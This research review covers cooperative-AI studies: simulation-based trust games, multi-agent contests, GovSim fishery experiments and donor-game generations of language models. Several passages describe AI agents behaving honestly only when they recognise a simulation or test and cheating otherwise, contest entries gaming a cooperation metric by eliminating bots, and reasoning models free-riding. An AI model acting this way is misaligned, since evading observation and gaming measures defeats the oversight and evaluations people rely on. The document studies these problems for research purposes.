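Kovařík and colleagues proved that if lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation that takes few enough resources allows an outcome better for both sides. In other games, simulation can hurt both. In one of their examples, two people could start a profitable business together, and one of them would then put her profit in a password-protected account. If her partner can simulate her choosing the password, he can steal the money, so she refuses to start the business. This is an argument for tools like ARIA's zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal one fact and hide the rest.

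The same laboratory found a way for agents to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a hypothetical device that shows both agents a simulation of themselves playing the game before they choose. The simulated agents first watch a simulation too, and so on. Each time, the device has a 1% chance of refusing to run another simulation, which ends the chain. An agent cannot tell whether it is real or simulated, and has only a 1% chance of being real.

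Suppose the agents of the two fishing companies use this device, and each holds back unless it has seen someone overfish in a simulation. An agent that overfishes earns 5 if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents watching it stop cooperating, and the real companies end up with 1 each. Overfishing therefore earns an average of 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04, while holding back earns 3. The device can also support extortion, because one agent can threaten to stop cooperating unless the other occasionally accepts an unfair result.

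### What the theory assumes and why it might last

In the trust game, Kovařík and colleagues assume that simulations are always accurate, that only Alice can run them, and that Bobble deploys the same AI whose code it shared. They also assume that the AI cannot tell a simulation from reality, or at least cannot act on the difference.

That last assumption can easily fail. Suppose Bobble's AI sometimes recognises a simulation and behaves honestly in it, but otherwise cheats. Even if Alice simulates the AI every time, cheating earns Bobble 150 whenever the AI recognises the simulation. If it recognises more than one simulation in six, cheating earns more than 25 on average, so Bobble does better by cheating than by being honest, however often Alice simulates.

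Defenders of theory can reply that its claims are conditional. Kovarik and colleagues use "AI agent" to mean anything from a short computer program to a large language model or a hypothetical future AI. They claim only that certain things follow if an agent is rational, not that AI agents will be rational. Such a result stays true when new models come out, whereas a survey of older models can become obsolete. Theorists can also study agents that nobody has built yet, which may be the ones that matter most for safety.

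This is a good argument for funding some theory, but a theoretical result can be permanently true and never apply to anything. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI Through an LLM Lens*, the blogger josephhewson1 tried to apply the laboratory's ideas to language models while taking the Cooperative AI Foundation's introductory course, and concluded that something always gets lost in the process. The blogger also pointed out, though, that software built around a language model can let it write and change its own code, which would make it more like the agents in the theory. So the theory may become more relevant as agents develop.

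### A contest for trained agents that a handwritten program won

The 2023 Melting Pot Contest on multi-agent reinforcement learning drew 672 submissions from 117 teams, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supported it with a grant. The organisers acknowledge the grant in their report, *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024).

Contestants entered agents in four simulated worlds with 7 to 16 players each. In one, called Clean Up, players have to divide their time between cleaning, which benefits everyone, and collecting rewards for themselves. In another, they have to share territory. The agents saw the worlds as small images, much as a video game player does.

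The organisers wanted to know whether agents that cooperate among themselves can also cooperate with unfamiliar ones. They trained their own players, called bots, which the contestants' agents did not meet in training. In some tests, the contestant's agents were the majority, playing with a few bots. In others, they were the minority in a group of bots with its own habits. Testing both matters because a habit that is harmless in one agent can be disastrous in many, as in the fishing game.

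Each team's score was the average reward of its own agents, on a scale where 0 matched the worst of the organisers' comparison agents and 1 matched the best. In the final phase, 23 teams faced 51 unseen scenarios, and 8 of the teams scored above 1.

The winning team wrote a separate set of rules by hand for each world instead of relying on reinforcement learning. The rules included a standard pathfinding method and a way to tell the team's own agents from the bots. The top two teams did very well in a few worlds and badly in the others. They could still rank highest because scores were averaged across worlds. For example, a team that scores 2 in two worlds and 0.2 in the other two averages 1.1, which beats a team that scores 1 in all four.

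High-scoring teams also often left the bots badly off. In one recorded game, two agents from the same team eliminated the only bot and then shared the territory. Only the team's own rewards counted, so the contest rewarded this behaviour as if it were cooperation.

Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have ranked the teams separately in each world, used more than one measure of the group's welfare, and made the final tests more different from the practice tests. They had assumed that trained agents would not exploit the difference between teammates and strangers, and had not prepared for handwritten rules that exploited it.

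A later analysis, *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), casts further doubt on the ranking. It estimated each entry's abilities using labels for the kinds of cooperation each scenario required. The top entries were more likely to score highly where no cooperation was needed, and some lower-ranked entries were better at cooperating. The contest is therefore poor evidence about which training methods produce cooperative agents. Its main value was showing how a reasonable measure of cooperation can fail when people compete to maximise it.

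### Language models that share a fishery

GovSim, the simulated fishery, is the best-known experiment with a link to the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation's grant for GovSim began in the same year the paper appeared, but Piatti and colleagues credit the foundation along with several public funders, so the foundation supported at least part of the work. Zhijing Jin, one of the lead authors, also held a PhD fellowship from Open Philanthropy. A little of Open Philanthropy's money therefore reached research on groups of agents, although it had no programme for such research.

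GPT-4o's survival rate of 53.3% comes from only 15 runs, of which 8 lasted the full twelve months. Its agents averaged 66 tons each, compared with the 120 tons an agent would have after taking 10 tons a month for a year. The models that emptied the lake immediately got 20 tons per agent and nothing afterwards.

Piatti and colleagues also tested whether a cooperative community could withstand a selfish newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months, and then a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The survival rate fell by three runs, to 5 out of 15 (33.3%). That drop could easily be chance, but the average catch also fell by almost half, to 34.8 tons, and the shares became much less equal. In some runs, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to fish less.

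A short reminder also made a large difference, this time for the better. The experimenters told each agent how much the group could take before the stock would shrink, and what would happen if everyone took more. This reminder, based on an idea philosophers call universalisation, made communities last four months longer on average. But it also meant the agents didn't have to calculate the limit themselves, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from moral reasoning and how much from knowing the right number.

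The models' arithmetic seems to have strongly affected how long their communities survived. The experimenters gave each model 150 problems in which it had to choose a sustainable catch by itself, and differences in these scores accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time. Even the best models chose a sustainable catch no more than 30% of the time when they had nobody to talk to, which helps explain why conversation was so useful.

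A year later, University of Amsterdam students Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the study in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. They had about 70 hours of computing time and paid the model fees themselves, so they ran each original setup only three times. They confirmed that large models such as GPT-4-turbo could sustain the fishery and smaller ones generally could not. In their runs, the large models succeeded with or without the reminder, while the smaller models failed without it.

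They also mixed DeepSeek-V3, a strong model, with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, and found that strong models could lead weaker ones to behave more sustainably. This is relevant to the 2026 joint call because agents with different owners will often run on different models. But the result came from only two combinations of the same two models, which is too little evidence to rely on yet.

Newer models mostly pass the original test, so researchers have made harder versions. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, a 2026 study modelled on GovSim, agents with unequal power used up a shared pool of money sooner and more often than agents with equal power did. Better arithmetic may be enough to pass the original test, but not the versions in which some agents can take advantage of others.

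Better reasoning may make some problems worse. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that language models built to reason at length became free-riders in public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common fund. The experiments ran from January to March 2025, so they too tested models that are now old.

### Cooperation over generations

Aron Vallinder, a fellow on the PIBBSS track that the Cooperative AI Foundation supports, and his mentor, Edward Hughes of Google DeepMind, studied whether groups of language models learn to cooperate over time. Their paper, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), acknowledges PIBBSS and Longview Philanthropy, so the Cooperative AI Foundation's support was indirect.

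In their donor game, each of 12 agents starts with 10 units of a resource. In each round, the agents pair up, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives twice that amount. The agents then swap roles and meet new partners. If everyone always gave everything, the recipients would have 30 units after the first round, and that amount would double each round to reach 61,440 after 12 rounds. The last donors would have nothing, so the average would be 30,720. But in any single round, a donor does best by giving nothing.

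No two agents meet twice, so an agent cannot repay the partner who helped it. Cooperation has to depend on reputation instead, and each agent can see how much its partner gave in the previous round and how that partner's own recent partners behaved. After 12 rounds, the richest half survive. Six new agents replace the rest and write their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. This continues for ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes compare this selection to users switching to the AI agents that have done best for others.

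Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over the generations, and only in three of its five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash made little progress, and GPT-4o became less generous. The outcome may depend heavily on the first generation. In Claude's three successful runs, its first agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources on average. In the other two, they gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs a minimum level of generosity at the start, although five runs are too few to locate the threshold.

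They then let donors punish a partner by spending some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the partner's. Punishment can help keep cooperation going in laboratory experiments with people. It helped Claude, which punished in only 0.06% of encounters, so the threat can be useful even when it is rarely carried out. Gemini punished in 14.29% of encounters and ended up much poorer, because frequent punishment mostly destroys wealth.

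At the listed prices, all 15 runs of the main experiment cost about $86 in model fees, so researchers could easily repeat it with newer models. The results are specific to three models from 2024, and every society consisted of copies of one model. Affonso's 2026 comparison of 25 models does not extend these results, because it used a prisoner's dilemma and did not test whether agents improve over generations.

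### The Concordia Contest

Many of the people who ran the Melting Pot Contest also organised its 2024 successor, the Concordia Contest, which replaced images with text and trained agents with language models. It was meant to test skills including keeping promises, negotiating and choosing partners, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* and thanked the foundation and Google DeepMind for sponsoring the contest.

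Entrants' agents faced five kinds of situation: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and reality show contestants playing short games. The strike is a typical mixed-motive game because all the workers gain if enough strike, but each one loses wages by joining.

Every agent ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Teams wrote only the software around it, such as instructions, memory and calculations. This stopped rich teams from winning by paying for a better model, but the results don't show how the agents would have done with one.

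There were 197 participants, and 25 teams entered agents in the evaluation. The organisers tested the agents in 14 unseen scenarios and scaled the scores from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). The average was 0.426, and only five agents did significantly better than a simple comparison agent. Persuasion, negotiation, following conventions, coordination and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required it.

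Persuasion was the ability that most distinguished the best agents. It could help or harm, since an agent that can persuade a worker to join a strike might also persuade someone to accept a bad deal. The organisers chose scenarios in which agents could succeed only by finding mutual gains, so they could not measure how agents would use persuasion in other settings.

Several contestants reported that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios than in the final tests. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores may therefore reflect agents designed too closely around those scenarios, as in Melting Pot, rather than the limits of language models in 2024. The contest shows what people could get out of a small model at the time, but it provides little evidence about current ones.

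### Do the games measure cooperation?

Even people close to the Cooperative AI Foundation criticised games of this kind. In the forum post that recommended studying agents' properties separately, they argued that cooperation in simple games is weak evidence of safe behaviour in the real world.

In a simple game such as the prisoner's dilemma, it is easy to see whether an agent cooperated but hard to know whether it would do so elsewhere. In a complicated game such as GovSim, it is hard to separate willingness to cooperate from general reasoning skill. The tests of a model's arithmetic suggest that it may empty the lake in the first month because it failed to work out what would happen, not because it was greedy.

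The wording of a game can also change models' behaviour when the payoffs stay the same. GovSim's three scenarios are mathematically identical, yet models did better with fish than with sheep or polluted water. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because an agent has to keep track of only one thing. Training data also probably includes discussions of famous games, so models may repeat the textbook answer instead of showing how they would treat a real rival.

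The critics were more worried about false reassurance. A model that cooperates because it is bad at pursuing its goals may stop once it improves. Affonso's figures partly fit this worry. GPT-5 Nano cooperated far less than the older GPT-4o Mini, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated about as often as GPT-4o Mini, so greater skill does not always reduce cooperation.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Alice faces the same problem if Bobble's AI can spot a simulation. A model is especially likely to recognise a test in a game about fishing villages, which looks nothing like the work that companies give their agents.

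The critics' alternative is to measure the capabilities and propensities that make cooperation more or less likely. They list 27 properties under five headings:

- **Motivation**, such as altruism, spite and patience.
- **Understanding itself and others**, such as judging whom to trust.
- **Communication and commitment**, such as keeping promises, persuading and threatening.
- **Attitudes to norms**, such as following rules and punishing those who break them.
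- **Strategic skill**, such as finding deals that benefit everyone and avoiding exploitation.

To test whether an agent keeps its promises when it would gain by breaking them, researchers could write ten ordinary tasks. In one, the agent promises a supplier a delivery slot and then gets a better offer for it. In another, it agrees to share data and later finds that a competitor would pay for it. If the agent keeps its word in nine of the ten, the result is unlikely to depend on the wording of one task. Because the tasks look more like normal work, it is also harder for the agent to recognise a test.

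The critics admit that researchers using this approach may choose the wrong properties or define them badly, and that a group can behave in ways nobody would predict from its members. They recommend using simulated games to check whether agents with certain properties behave as predicted, instead of treating a score in the game as the result. They also warn that many of the propensities of today's models come from training for helpfulness, so agents trained for other purposes may behave quite differently.

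The experimenters had anticipated some of this criticism. Piatti and colleagues acknowledge that real fisheries are far more complicated, but argue that simple scenarios let researchers study cooperation systematically and were already difficult for the models of the time. They also say that open conversation makes GovSim much more realistic than the usual behavioural economics games. Vallinder and Hughes chose the donor game because its results are easy to interpret. They claim only to have disproved the idea that language models can always develop human-like cooperation, and one clear failure is enough to do that.

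Experimenters have also been moving toward the critics' approach. GovSim tested skills separately, and both contest reports estimated agents' abilities from their results in different scenarios.

The critics are right that a high score in one of these games shouldn't count as evidence that an agent is safe. Low scores are more informative. An agent that recognises a test usually has a reason to behave well, so test recognition should raise scores more often than it lowers them. An agent that cannot preserve the fish in a simulated lake when it knows exactly how fast they reproduce will probably struggle with a real lake. But experimenters still have to find out why it failed, because poor arithmetic and selfishness require different remedies.

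### Testing theory on language models

Reputation is a good subject for comparing the methods because researchers can study it with all of them. In the standard theory of the donor game, an agent helps partners who have helped others. This strategy can resist selfish agents if the probability of knowing a partner's reputation, multiplied by the benefit of a gift, is greater than the gift's cost. If the benefit is twice the cost, agents need to know their partner's reputation more than half the time. A theorist can prove this without running a model, but cannot prove that a given language model will adopt the strategy.

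Reinforcement learning could show whether agents discover the strategy without having read about human reputations. But the agents will learn whatever earns the most reward in their particular environment, which may not be what the designers intended, as the Melting Pot Contest showed. Experiments with language models can show what particular models do with information about reputation, but explaining why requires further tests, and the results may change with the next model.

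Among the studies linked to the foundation's money, Vallinder and Hughes came closest to joining theory and experiment. The theory predicts a weakness in judging people only by their last action. If Ben refuses to help Carl because Carl is selfish, anyone who sees only the refusal will think badly of Ben, although he was right. Agents may then help everyone to protect their own reputations, which lets selfish agents prosper again. A more stable rule also considers whom Ben refused to help.

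Vallinder and Hughes therefore compared agents that could see up to three steps back with agents that could see only one. When agents saw only one step back, cooperation grew less among Claude agents, and the small gains among Gemini agents disappeared. This fits the theory, but it does not prove that the agents used the information to judge whether a refusal was justified, because an agent that sees more of the past also learns how generous the whole group is.

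Conitzer's laboratory is now doing similar work with newer models, as in *Coopshift*. *CoopEval* (2026) compares mechanisms for sustaining cooperation among language-model agents in social dilemmas, so it can test whether mechanisms that work for ideal players also work for these agents.

The game between Alice and Bobble would make an especially good test because many people would expect Alice to simulate less as the price of simulation rises, while the theory predicts that she will simulate just as often. Researchers could have language models play both roles many times, with simulations costing $1,000, $7,000 or $15,000. In the cooperative equilibrium, Alice should simulate about 83% of the time at every price, while Bobble's rate of cheating rises from 1% to 7% to 15%. If the models playing Alice simulated less at higher prices, the theory would be a poor guide to their behavior, even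 though its theorems would still be true.
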